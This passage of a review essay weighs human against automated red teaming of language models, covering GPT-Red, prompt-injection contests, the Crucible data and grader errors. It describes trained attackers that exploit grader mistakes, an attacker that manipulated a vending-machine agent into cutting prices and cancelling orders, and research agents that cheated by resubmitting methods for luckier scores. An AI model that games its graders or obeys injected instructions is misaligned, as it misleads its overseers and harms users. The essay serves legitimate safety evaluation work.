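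A companion study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examines why the attacker's variety shrinks. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so an attacker rewarded only for success benefits from repeating similar attacks. Updating the defender only delayed the narrowing. After twelve rounds, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against a defender that was also learning, compared with 50% against a fixed one. Both studies come from one Microsoft researcher. The first used small models and only 26 kinds of harmful behaviour, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier systems. The mechanism probably does, because it needs only a reward for success and a weakness that is easy to exploit repeatedly.

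OpenAI met the same problem on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing as it used for this stage of training its recent flagship models. The attacker and defenders train at the same time through self-play. In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as reading e-mail or editing code, and the attacker gets a goal and one place to insert hostile material. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if its final attack is valid and works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

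In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so it would have to look for each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that beat one model did not always beat the others. This approach has an advantage over a diversity score because rewording an attack gains nothing if the defender already resists it. But a failure to transfer shows only that attacks differ between targets. To judge variety against the same target, Wallace and colleagues also relied on reading the attacks.

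Directly rewarding an attacker for variety can also fail. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) added such a reward to an attacker built at Nvidia. Some training runs produced more varied and more successful attacks, while others collapsed and left very poor attackers. A team using such a reward therefore has to compare several runs before trusting any of them.

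### How much human input the attackers still use

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to measure how much humans contribute. Its system has two agents. One searches recent jailbreak research, chooses promising methods, writes code for them and tests them. The other chooses and combines attacks, using a record of what has worked before. The researchers started the attack library with four attacks based on human work, and the system added eight more.

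They then ran the system on Llama-3.1-70B with different parts of the library:

| Attacks in the library | Share of test prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| Human-devised only | 0.75 |
| Machine-proposed only | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.82 |

(One sentence in their paper gives 0.86 for the full system, but two tables and another passage give 0.82, so 0.86 is probably a mistake.)

If this comparison used all 240 prompts in the study's main test, the gap between the first two rows is about seven prompts, too few to show that the machine's proposals are better. The second and third rows are more informative, because they suggest that the system loses only about four points without its human-devised attacks. But the label "machine-proposed" overstates the machine's role, since the agent found many of its ideas in human-written papers, although it also combined principles from several papers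 into attacks of its own. The experiment shows that software can take over reading about attacks, coding them and choosing among them, but it can't show how the system would do if people stopped inventing them.

GPT-Red gives better evidence that software can invent attacks. During training it found a class of prompt injection that worked against a wide range of models. Wallace and colleagues say the class was new at the time, and another group discovered it independently. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that automated attackers tend to repeat known tactics or produce novel attacks that fail, and this is a counterexample from OpenAI itself. GPT-Red also outscored human red teamers in one comparison, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

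Padmakumar and colleagues tested their attacker for a different kind of independence, the ability to pursue goals it had never trained on. They built it from a small open model, Qwen3-8B. People stated each goal in ordinary language, and a much larger model did the rest of the preparation, writing specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a marking scheme.

The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on goals from its training, compared with 33.89% for the same model before training. On unseen goals, it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% before training. The gain was about 51 percentage points on familiar goals and 8 on unseen ones. Comparisons before and after training are fair within each set of goals, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because a language model graded attempts at the familiar goals and fixed programs called detectors graded attempts at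 the unseen ones. Most of what the attacker had learned was specific to the goals it had practised, so a company concerned about a new kind of harm can't assume that a strong general score covers it.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent from Dreadnode, a company that sells red-teaming software. The agent takes instructions in plain language, selects and runs attacks, scores the replies and writes the report. In the paper's case study, it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, using 68 goals from Dreadnode's own datasets. The operator wrote no code and only had to describe the objectives and review the results.

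About 60% is a better estimate of how often the model complied than Dreadnode's headline success rate of about 85%. The higher figure matches the share of attacks that the system recorded as "findings", 573 out of 674. But the system classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks and another 20 as partial ones. At least 152 findings must therefore be attacks that it also classed as refusals, and it rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. One model also served as both attacker and judge, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the attacks and their scores.

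The saving in labour is still believable, since a person could hardly write and score thousands of attempts in an afternoon. The case study shows that software can run a campaign quickly, but Dheekonda and colleagues say they have not formally compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, so a skilled person might have chosen better ones.

### Attackers that fool the grader

All of these figures depend on graders, and graders make mistakes. Reward hacking occurs when an attacker learns to exploit those mistakes because it is rewarded for doing so. Suppose a grader wrongly counts one unusual kind of refusal as a success. This might hardly matter in a random sample, but a trained attacker may discover the error and elicit little besides that kind of refusal. The measured success rate would then rise while the test became less useful.

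*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes several forms of this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. One attacker had to get a given piece of personal information past a detector. It could appear to succeed by leaving the information out, since the detector would then correctly find nothing. The bank's system now gives credit only if the information is there. In earlier tests, manual checks had also shown that the automatic scores overstated the number of confirmed breaches.

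The team then checked the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8, the language model it used as a judge. From these, it selected 274 attacks that the judge had marked as successful, even though the judge's explanation suggested that the attack had achieved something other than its goal. One author read all 274 and confirmed that none had reached the assigned goal. Because the team had selected suspicious cases, this gives no error rate for the judge. It does show that the judge made errors, which a person found by comparing each reply with the original goal.

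Software could then do much of the same check. A specialised decision model called Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false successes, or 81%. But Jev may just be strict, because it also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited in a larger set of the bank's tests. Some of those rejections may have been right, but we can't tell how many without human verdicts on the larger set. Liu and colleagues therefore say that the bank would need broader independent labels before letting such a model replace the judge.

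More varied grading seems to make reward hacking harder. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of it when they trained an attacker on one goal with a fixed detector, and found no significant examples when they used many goals and a separate marking scheme for each. Fixed detectors can also be crude. The malware detector in the single-goal experiments looked for code in the reply, and one of the published "successes" is a basic script for monitoring network traffic, which a security specialist would probably have rejected. Padmakumar and colleagues say they would have preferred human evaluation, but that judging their unseen goals takes specialist expertise.

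OpenAI has automated many of the checks in GPT-Red. Programs and language models reject attacks that alter something a real attacker couldn't reach, and give them no reward. For jailbreaks, OpenAI added a filter against attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to reformat it. Another filter removes conversations that no plausible user would have. Software now applies all these rules during training, but people first had to recognise these tactics as cheating. People also still catch individual errors. When GPT-5.6 was tested against a set of human-written attacks, the grader recorded one success, but a person found that the grader was wrong.

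Harmful replies that the grader misses are harder for people to catch than false alarms. Perez and colleagues pointed out that human annotators can check the replies a grader flags, so a false alarm takes some time to review but need not distort the result. A harmful reply that the grader passes ends up among perhaps hundreds of thousands of replies that nobody reads. The researchers suggest flagging replies at a lower threshold, which catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms. A company that has people review only flagged replies does little about the failures its grader misses.

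### Choosing what counts as harm

A grader can't recognise a failure without some definition of one. Perez and colleagues found, for example, that their chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details. Software generated the questions and collected the replies, but the researchers first had to suspect that contact details might be a problem. They report that writing a prompt for a new kind of failure typically took a few minutes, so the value of the human work lies in thinking of the failure.

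Later systems automate part of this job. Beutel and colleagues had a model expand a few sample goals into thousands, and AutoRedTeamer can write test cases for 314 risk categories given only their names. GPT-Red's training scenarios come largely from ordinary tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, with a place added for the attack. People no longer need to write each goal or scenario, but they still supply the categories, and somebody has to check that what the software writes fits the intended meaning of each category.

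That check matters because the software that prepares the prompts can alter the goals. On some of the unseen goals that Padmakumar and colleagues tested, it altered them so much that the attacker was pursuing one thing while the detector looked for another. Both the trained and the untrained attackers scored zero on those goals, and someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the target was safe against those attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend vetting the goal descriptions carefully, which a person could do before the run for very little money.

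Somebody also has to decide how much each failure matters. In Dreadnode's case study, instructions for self-harm and a job advertisement in gendered language both scored 1.0, the maximum. The system rated the severity of the first as critical and the second as high, using rules that combine the score with a category of harm. A hospital, a recruitment firm and a games company might want different rules. The platform lets reviewers change a verdict or its severity and then recalculates the totals, but reviewers may disagree with each other.

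GPT-Red also depended on people when it attacked a working product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its objectives on the real machine: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red worked out the attacks itself, but OpenAI's researchers had told it what would count as damage to the business.

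## Comparisons of human and automated testers

Software can find many flaws with little help, but a company deciding whether to pay human testers as well needs to know what each would find on the same target. Researchers have published several comparisons since 2025, but in most of them people and software had different tasks, numbers of tries or budgets, which could explain much of the result.

### The Crucible data

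Dreadnode, which sells red-teaming software, also runs a free practice site called Crucible. Users win each challenge there by getting a language model to reveal or do something it must not. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type attempts into a chat window or send them from their own program, and the site checked each win automatically.

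Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. They solved 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand and 69.5% when they automated at least some of the work. The automated group covers 347 cases, each one user's work on one challenge. Users relied on programs alone in 160 of these cases and solved 76.9% of them. They mixed typing and programs in the other 187 and solved 63.1%.

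The gap between 69.5% and 47.6% is weak support for handing red teaming to AI agents, though Dheekonda and colleagues cite it as a reason to do so. In the study that produced these figures, "automated" means that a person wrote a script and ran it. That person still picked the challenge and usually had to think of the attack. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about software working alone.

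Users also chose their own method, but any preference for automating easier challenges explains almost none of the gap between automated and manual solve rates. Weighting each challenge's manual solve rate by the number of users who automated that challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost exactly the overall manual rate. This figure is approximate because the study's table rounds its percentages. Automation also had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on several of those only a handful of people used automation.

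Differences between users are a more likely explanation. Someone who writes a script probably knows more about language models than someone who tries a few messages, and is probably more motivated to win. The median user made 18 attempts in all, the most active made 37,698, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Because Mulla and colleagues did not assign methods to users, they can't separate the effect of the script from the effect of the person who wrote it.

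The labels make this worse. Users did not report how they worked, so the researchers inferred it from the logs. Their starting rules counted a session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and a session with ten or fewer as manual. A visitor who gives up after three messages thus becomes a manual failure, and there is hardly any way to become an automated failure so cheaply. For less obvious sessions, the researchers used a trained classifier and then two language models as judges. GPT-4o labelled 881 sessions automated and Claude 3.7 labelled 580, so the judges disagreed about at least 301 sessions. That is a lot in a study that counted 868 automated sessions altogether. (One judge's vote was supposedly enough, in which case the total should have been at least 881.)

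Users who combined typing with scripts did worse than users who only ran scripts. This hybrid figure bears most directly on mixed testing, but it may partly reflect which users ended up in the hybrid group. A user who solves a challenge by typing for five minutes has no reason to write a script and never enters that group, so many hybrid cases probably began with somebody failing by hand. Mulla and colleagues discuss a similar selection effect. They still recommend that people look for promising ideas and use programs to try out the variations, which may well be good advice, though their success rates don't establish it.

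They also report that people were about 5.2 times faster when they did succeed. The timing data are too inconsistent to support any such number:

- The text gives median times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly 8.
- It gives a manual time of 167 minutes for a challenge on which, according to the table, nobody succeeded by hand.
- The table's heading is in hours, while the text uses minutes.

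Even clean data would flatter people here, because nobody automates a challenge that they can solve in two minutes.

A later benchmark, AIRTBench, comes closer to testing software alone. Language models attack 70 challenges by themselves, and the best of them solved 61%, according to Dheekonda and colleagues. We can't compare this with the 47.6% for Crucible's manual users, because the challenges and the number of tries differ. Both tests are also limited because the challenge designer has planted a weakness and decided what counts as winning, so the attacker doesn't have to think up a failure that nobody has defined yet.

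### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Automated sessions on Crucible averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. This 59-fold difference could produce a large gap in results even if the scripts contained no better ideas than the typed messages.

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is

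1 − (1 − p)^n

Here is the result for Crucible's overall success rate per attempt, and for its easiest and hardest challenges:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 472 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97% (all attempts) | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 28.14% (easiest challenge) | 93% | practically certain |
| 0.03% (hardest challenge) | 0.2% | 13% |

Going by the first row, a script should succeed almost every time, and a person typing eight messages should usually fail. The actual gap was much smaller, partly because the challenges vary so much in difficulty that the 1.97% average describes few of them. On the hardest, a run of 472 tries still fails about seven times in eight, while on the easiest a person hardly needs a script.

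Repeated attempts also resemble each other. Suppose a script's 472 messages are variations on five ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together. The script has then made only five independent attempts. If each has a 1.97% chance of success, its overall chance is about 9%, lower than that of a person who tries eight different things. Researchers found the same narrowing in trained attackers. People repeat themselves too, but a good tester learns something from each refusal, so the eighth message may have a better chance than the first. A script that adjusts to replies has the same advantage.

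Mulla and colleagues describe one automated session that succeeded on its 614th attempt, and they think a person would have abandoned that line of attack after a few dozen failures. A manual session on another challenge succeeded on its twelfth attempt. How much a company should worry about flaws that take hundreds of attempts to find depends on whether a real attacker could make that many before the company suspended the account.

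### People against a search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, came closer to a direct comparison. They tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections would hold against attackers who adapted to them. One attacker was a search program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an attack, building on the versions that score best. They also held an online contest with over 500 participants. The human testers, taken together, succeeded in every scenario they tried, while the search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both attempted.

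Nasr and colleagues warn against reading this result as a clear win for people. They counted a scenario as a human success if any participant broke it, and as many as several hundred people might have worked on the same scenario independently. The search program got one run per scenario, with up to 800 tries. Its results varied a lot between runs, so several runs might have raised its score considerably.

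Individual scores are much closer to the program's. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program scored higher than the other two participants. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

Skill varies widely in an open contest, so the average success rate mostly reflects beginners and people who resubmit the same thing. It is of little use to a developer worried about expert attackers. Counting the tries needed for a first success is no fairer, because each automated try costs much less. A program that needs 200 tries may finish sooner and cost less than a person who needs 20. Nasr and colleagues conclude that both success rates and numbers of tries are hard to compare between human and automated testers.

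The rewards also differed. The contest gave higher scores for shorter attacks and paid $200 for the shortest successful one on each challenge. Participants therefore had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked instead of looking for a new one.

Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that human testers add something to automated testing. In about nine of the 29 scenarios, somebody in the contest succeeded where a single run of a capable search program had failed. The experiment does not show whether a company should cover such gaps by hiring people or by running the program again.

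### Public contests and bounties

Contests are now a common way to get many people to attack the same models. In spring 2025 the security firm Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one in which participants tried to make anonymous AI agents do specific harmful things. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and The Decoder reported nearly 2,000 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes prizes for total successes, speed and being the first to break a target.

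*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest in late 2025 that focused on prompt injection. The contest covered 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its final reply, so that the user wouldn't notice.

| | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Prompt-injection contest, late 2025 |
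|---|---|---|
| Participants | nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |
| Prize money per participant | about $86 | $86 |

The prizes came to less than $5 per working attack, which doesn't reflect the cost of the labour. These totals count attempts but leave out the hours spent on them. If each of the 464 participants in the second contest spent ten hours on it, and a specialist's time is worth $150 an hour, they contributed nearly $700,000 of work for $40,000 in prizes.

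Some people accept those terms because they enjoy the work. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles a 23-year-old security engineer who began jailbreaking models for fun. He entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge, a rate at which no company could staff an internal red team.

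The number of successes also overstates the number of flaws. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks only when the text was identical, so a slightly reworded attack counted again. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end of the contest, which could mean that the models had a very large number of weaknesses, or only that participants kept reusing attacks that had worked.

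The comparison also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Their success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Comparing the second figure with the success rate of a program that submits every attempt would make people look much better, partly because they had already discarded failed attempts.

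A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a company may gain more from hiring two of them than from inviting 200 others. The average participant's performance is therefore a poor guide to what a good red teamer can do.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the second contest, argues for this kind of testing in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Real attackers keep changing their techniques, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. CAISI also found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that good testers are best used on the hardest targets. The argument doesn't require human testers, however, since a program that kept inventing new attacks would serve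 the same purpose.

Human red-teaming contests may help build automated attackers. According to Forbes, about 15,000 security specialists use Gray Swan's contest platform, and the company trains its automated attacker, Shade, on the data they produce. If Shade outperforms a human tester, some of its skill will have come from human testers. Someone who compared only their test results would credit all of that skill to the software.

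The contests have continued with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the prompt-injection contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It describes a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, which Reflection co-sponsors and calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge to date. The security company CrowdStrike opened another contest on 31 August with a $100,000 prize pool, and its *Agents of Chaos* (2026) invites anyone who can type to take part.

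Developers also run their own bounties. OpenAI launched one for safety problems in its agents on 25 March 2026, according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). The maximum reward is a poor guide to what a typical finding costs.

### GPT-Red against human testers

In 2026 OpenAI reported a result opposite to that of the contest Nasr and colleagues ran. It ran GPT-Red, its trained attacker, on an internal copy of the prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI says GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

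A lack of human effort may not explain much of this very large gap. The human figure may come from the public contest, where participants made an average of about 510 attempts on each model in each scenario. However, they could leave a difficult scenario for an easier one, so GPT-5.1's hardest scenarios may have received far fewer attempts.

The budgets were very unequal. GPT-Red had undergone long and costly training, while contest participants had at most three weeks and the chance of a prize. For OpenAI, which can use GPT-Red on every new model, the training may still have been cheap per flaw found. A company without such an attacker can't assume a commercial product would do as well. OpenAI was also reporting on its own system, and the target was a 2025 model.

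The two percentages also don't show how far the successes overlapped, which would be the most useful thing to know. The human testers' 13% could lie entirely within GPT-Red's 84%, in which case they added nothing on this measure, or entirely within the 16% that GPT-Red failed to break, in which case they covered most of what it missed. A list of the scenarios each side broke would show the overlap.

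OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its later models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The training evidently worked against GPT-Red, but once a developer has trained a model to resist an attacker, that attacker's failure is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe. The developer needs a tester that tends to try different attacks, which could be a person or a separately trained program.

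People and software testing the same model often receive different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions used in earlier exercises. Instructions for people tended to be longer, more specific to a field and designed to draw on the tester's expertise, while those for AI agents more often described harm in general terms. People also typically tested through a chat window, whereas agents had programming access to a wider range of systems. If a doctor finds a medical flaw that an agent missed, the reason may be that the agent's instructions didn't mention medicine.

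Conventional security testing, which targets ordinary computer systems, offers some related evidence. Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarises a December 2025 study by Stanford and Gray Swan in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at breaking into real systems, at a fraction of the cost. Gray Swan sells automated testing, so it has an interest in the result. A minority of the professionals may also have done better than the agents, and they are the ones a company would want to hire.

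*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that humans and AI working together always outperform either alone. It found that people using AI on security challenges often limited the results through poor prompting and gaps in knowledge. The researchers then ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges as the human teams, with a budget of roughly $3 per challenge. The agents used models that had also been available to the human teams, all from 2025 or earlier. Few comparisons in AI red teaming match the tools on both sides this carefully.

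### Automated researchers and human ideas

Anthropic has published a more controlled comparison with a 2026 model, though it tested fixing failures rather than finding them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to train bad behaviour out of smaller models. The ten behaviours included complying with jailbreaks and obeying prompt injections. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score on public benchmarks. It could also read the other four agents' findings.

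The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at roughly $4 an hour each cost about $130 over that time, not counting the computing for the training. A person at $150 an hour could cost up to $1,200 for a single idea.

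Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and had only one try. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a normal curve, the expected top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Luck does not fully explain the result, though, because the agents' best methods also did well on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

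A second experiment tested the value of human judgement more directly. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, which suggests that an expert's initial guidance does not reliably improve automated work. However, both groups had access to the same survey of published research, so the runs without a human idea still drew on a great deal of human thinking.

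The task also suited the agents because people had already defined each failure and built a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues point out that when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no measure to improve against. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. If red teaming works the same way, the money is best spent on people who can notice new kinds of failure, and there is less reason to pay people to suggest variations on known ones.

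Somebody also has to watch the agents, because reward hacking is evidently not limited to trained attackers. A monitoring program, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing what it flagged, caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs. Mostly, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### A trial that could settle it

Nobody seems to have published a trial that gives human and automated testers equal budgets to test a 2026 flagship model, though one would not be hard to design.

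The organisers would take one product, such as the imaginary e-mail assistant, and keep it unchanged with all its safeguards on. They would recruit qualified testers and randomly assign them to work either by hand or with automated tools. A third group would be automated attackers that ran without human help after setup. Random assignment would remove the main problem with the Crucible data, where the keener users may have been the ones who wrote scripts. Each group would need many teams so that one brilliant tester could not decide the result.

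Every team would get the same budget and could make as many attempts as it allowed. At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, $10,000 buys about 67 hours of a specialist's time or 2,500 hours of an agent's. The software's cost should also include computing, setup, the time people spend checking its reports, and a share of the cost of training the attacking model. For a model like GPT-Red, that share could be large unless many campaigns split the cost.

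All the teams would receive the same threat model and access, but no list of failures to look for, because deciding what to look for is the part of the job that people are supposed to do best.

The comparison should count the distinct, serious flaws each team finds. Judges would read the reports in a standard format, without knowing which team sent them, and decide whether each flaw was real and how much damage it could do. They would also need a rule for duplicates, fixed in advance. One reasonable rule is to count two attacks as one flaw if a single fix stops both, so a thousand rewordings of one prompt injection might count once.

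A company could not decide what to pay for from the totals alone, because people and software may find the same flaws. Suppose software finds 30 serious flaws for $10,000 and people find 10 for the same price. If software also found eight of those 10, adding people brings the total to 32. If it found only two of them, the total rises to 38. If spending the second $10,000 on more software would have brought the total to 35, hiring people is the worse choice in the first case and the better one in the second.

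To get more from such a trial at little cost, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking the complete record of a run and working out afterwards what the same run would have achieved on a smaller budget. The organisers could then estimate how many flaws each group had found by the time it had spent $2,000. These estimates are fairly reliable for software that works the same way whatever its budget, but less so for people, because a tester who knows she has only 13 hours will plan them differently from the first 13 hours of a longer trial.

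The organisers could also plant a few known flaws to see how many each group missed, but they could only plant flaws that somebody had already thought of.

With ten teams in each of the three groups, the testing would cost $300,000, plus the judges' time. That is less than twice the prize pool of the spring 2025 agent contest, so a large developer could easily afford it. The developer would also have to let the organisers publish the number of serious flaws found in its product, which it may be less willing to do.

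## Studies of the people who do the testing

Any comparison of people with software depends on which people took part. The contests suggest that a few testers are far better than the rest. A fair comparison would also need judges who agree on what counts as a serious flaw. Studies of the testers give some idea of how much skill and judgement vary.

### Anthropic's 324 testers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's early chatbots from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork.

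Each tester talked to a chatbot, usually for one to four turns, and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the tester saw two replies and picked the worse one. This doubled the chance of catching a bad reply and gave Anthropic a large set of human choices for training a program to score harm. Testers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by those ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time.

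About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. These counts don't measure how good anyone was at the work. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more by working faster, and some reused one template with different words filled in.

Ganguli and colleagues used a statistical model to score each tester's skill, after allowing for the chatbot under attack, the harmfulness of the tester's stated aim and the site the tester came from. Some testers were particularly effective and others were not. This is better evidence of differences in skill than the Crucible data, because Anthropic assigned the chatbots at random, so nobody could choose an easy target. However, the scores came from the program Anthropic had trained on testers' choices, so they partly measure how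 well each person matched the group's idea of harm.

The crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attacks but never tried to get harmful code out of the models, although the training data included code. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the dataset. Adding a few people with different knowledge might have helped more than adding another hundred similar crowdworkers.

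The testers' pay came to at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. If so, replacing every tester with free software would have saved only about a tenth of the cost, though a company that hires specialists would spend much more on wages.

### How far people agree about harm

To see whether others shared the testers' view of their own success, Ganguli and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 conversations and had three reviewers rate each one. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

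κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale for the original tester and the three reviewers together. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. They describe this as "poor to fair agreement".

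If two raters each call 35% of attacks successful, they would agree by chance on 54.5% of cases (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then means that they agree on about 77% of cases and disagree on about 23%.

Anyone comparing the success rates of two campaigns therefore needs to know whether the same people graded both, because one panel may be stricter. The figure also gives a fairer standard for software. On these assumptions, a program that agreed with a human reviewer 77% of the time would agree with that person about as often as another person would.

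Agreement was low partly because Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Raters would presumably agree more often about clearer failures. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, distinguish "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, whose definition and seriousness people dispute, from "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, which nearly everyone considers unacceptable. Of the 104 research papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones.

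Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong because it draws attention away from failures that are unacceptable in any setting. But fixed rules are hardest to write for disputed risks, so a company may need human judgement most for these. Raters are also least likely to agree about them, so a company could use several raters and record their disagreements, since a split verdict may mean that its policy is unclear.

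### What interviews reveal about the work

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, just after ChatGPT's release made this a popular hobby. They began with those who posted most about it online, then asked them to suggest others. Job titles ranged from senior research scientist to "inventory at a weed farm". The interviews averaged just under an hour, and the researchers asked people to demonstrate an attack while explaining their thinking.

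The researchers labelled passages in the recordings, grouped the labels and built a theory from the groups. They identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Most interviewees did not describe the work as planned engineering, and one compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". Curiosity and fun were strong motives, along with some concern about harm.

Testers also borrowed heavily from each other. One interviewee insisted that most of the examples in his own article were other people's. A good tester's skill may therefore depend on a community that shares its discoveries, which complicates the case for paying for an individual's judgement. A confidentiality agreement that keeps testers out of that community could make them less useful.

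Inie and colleagues include manual work in their definition of red teaming, but they set out to study people who write attacks by hand, so the definition is not evidence that the work has to be manual. Their sample was mostly male. They approached 12 people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part.

Professional red teams may be quite different from enthusiasts. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with those who did, including in-house and outsourced testers and product managers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red teaming experience. If that is at all typical, a company that pays for "human expertise" should ask who will do the testing.

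Ren and colleagues found that some harms to vulnerable users were discovered only after release, and that red teams paid too little attention to how real users behave. They blame this largely on organisations that resist change. Testers may therefore have good judgement that their employers don't use.

Interviews are a good way to learn how people choose a target, where they get ideas and what stops them from reporting a problem. Even one person's account can show that a method exists, so Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting how many people said something. They state that they aim to build a theory rather than test hypotheses.

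A company can't learn from interviews how many flaws red teaming prevents. Interviewees may remember their clever successes better than their many dull failures, and they can't know which of the flaws they found would have hurt anybody. To estimate that number, researchers would have to follow similar products that received different amounts of testing and count the problems that appeared later.

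### What different backgrounds add

Developers often say they need testers who know other languages, local politics, medicine or law. This is plausible, but few of these studies measure what difference such knowledge makes.

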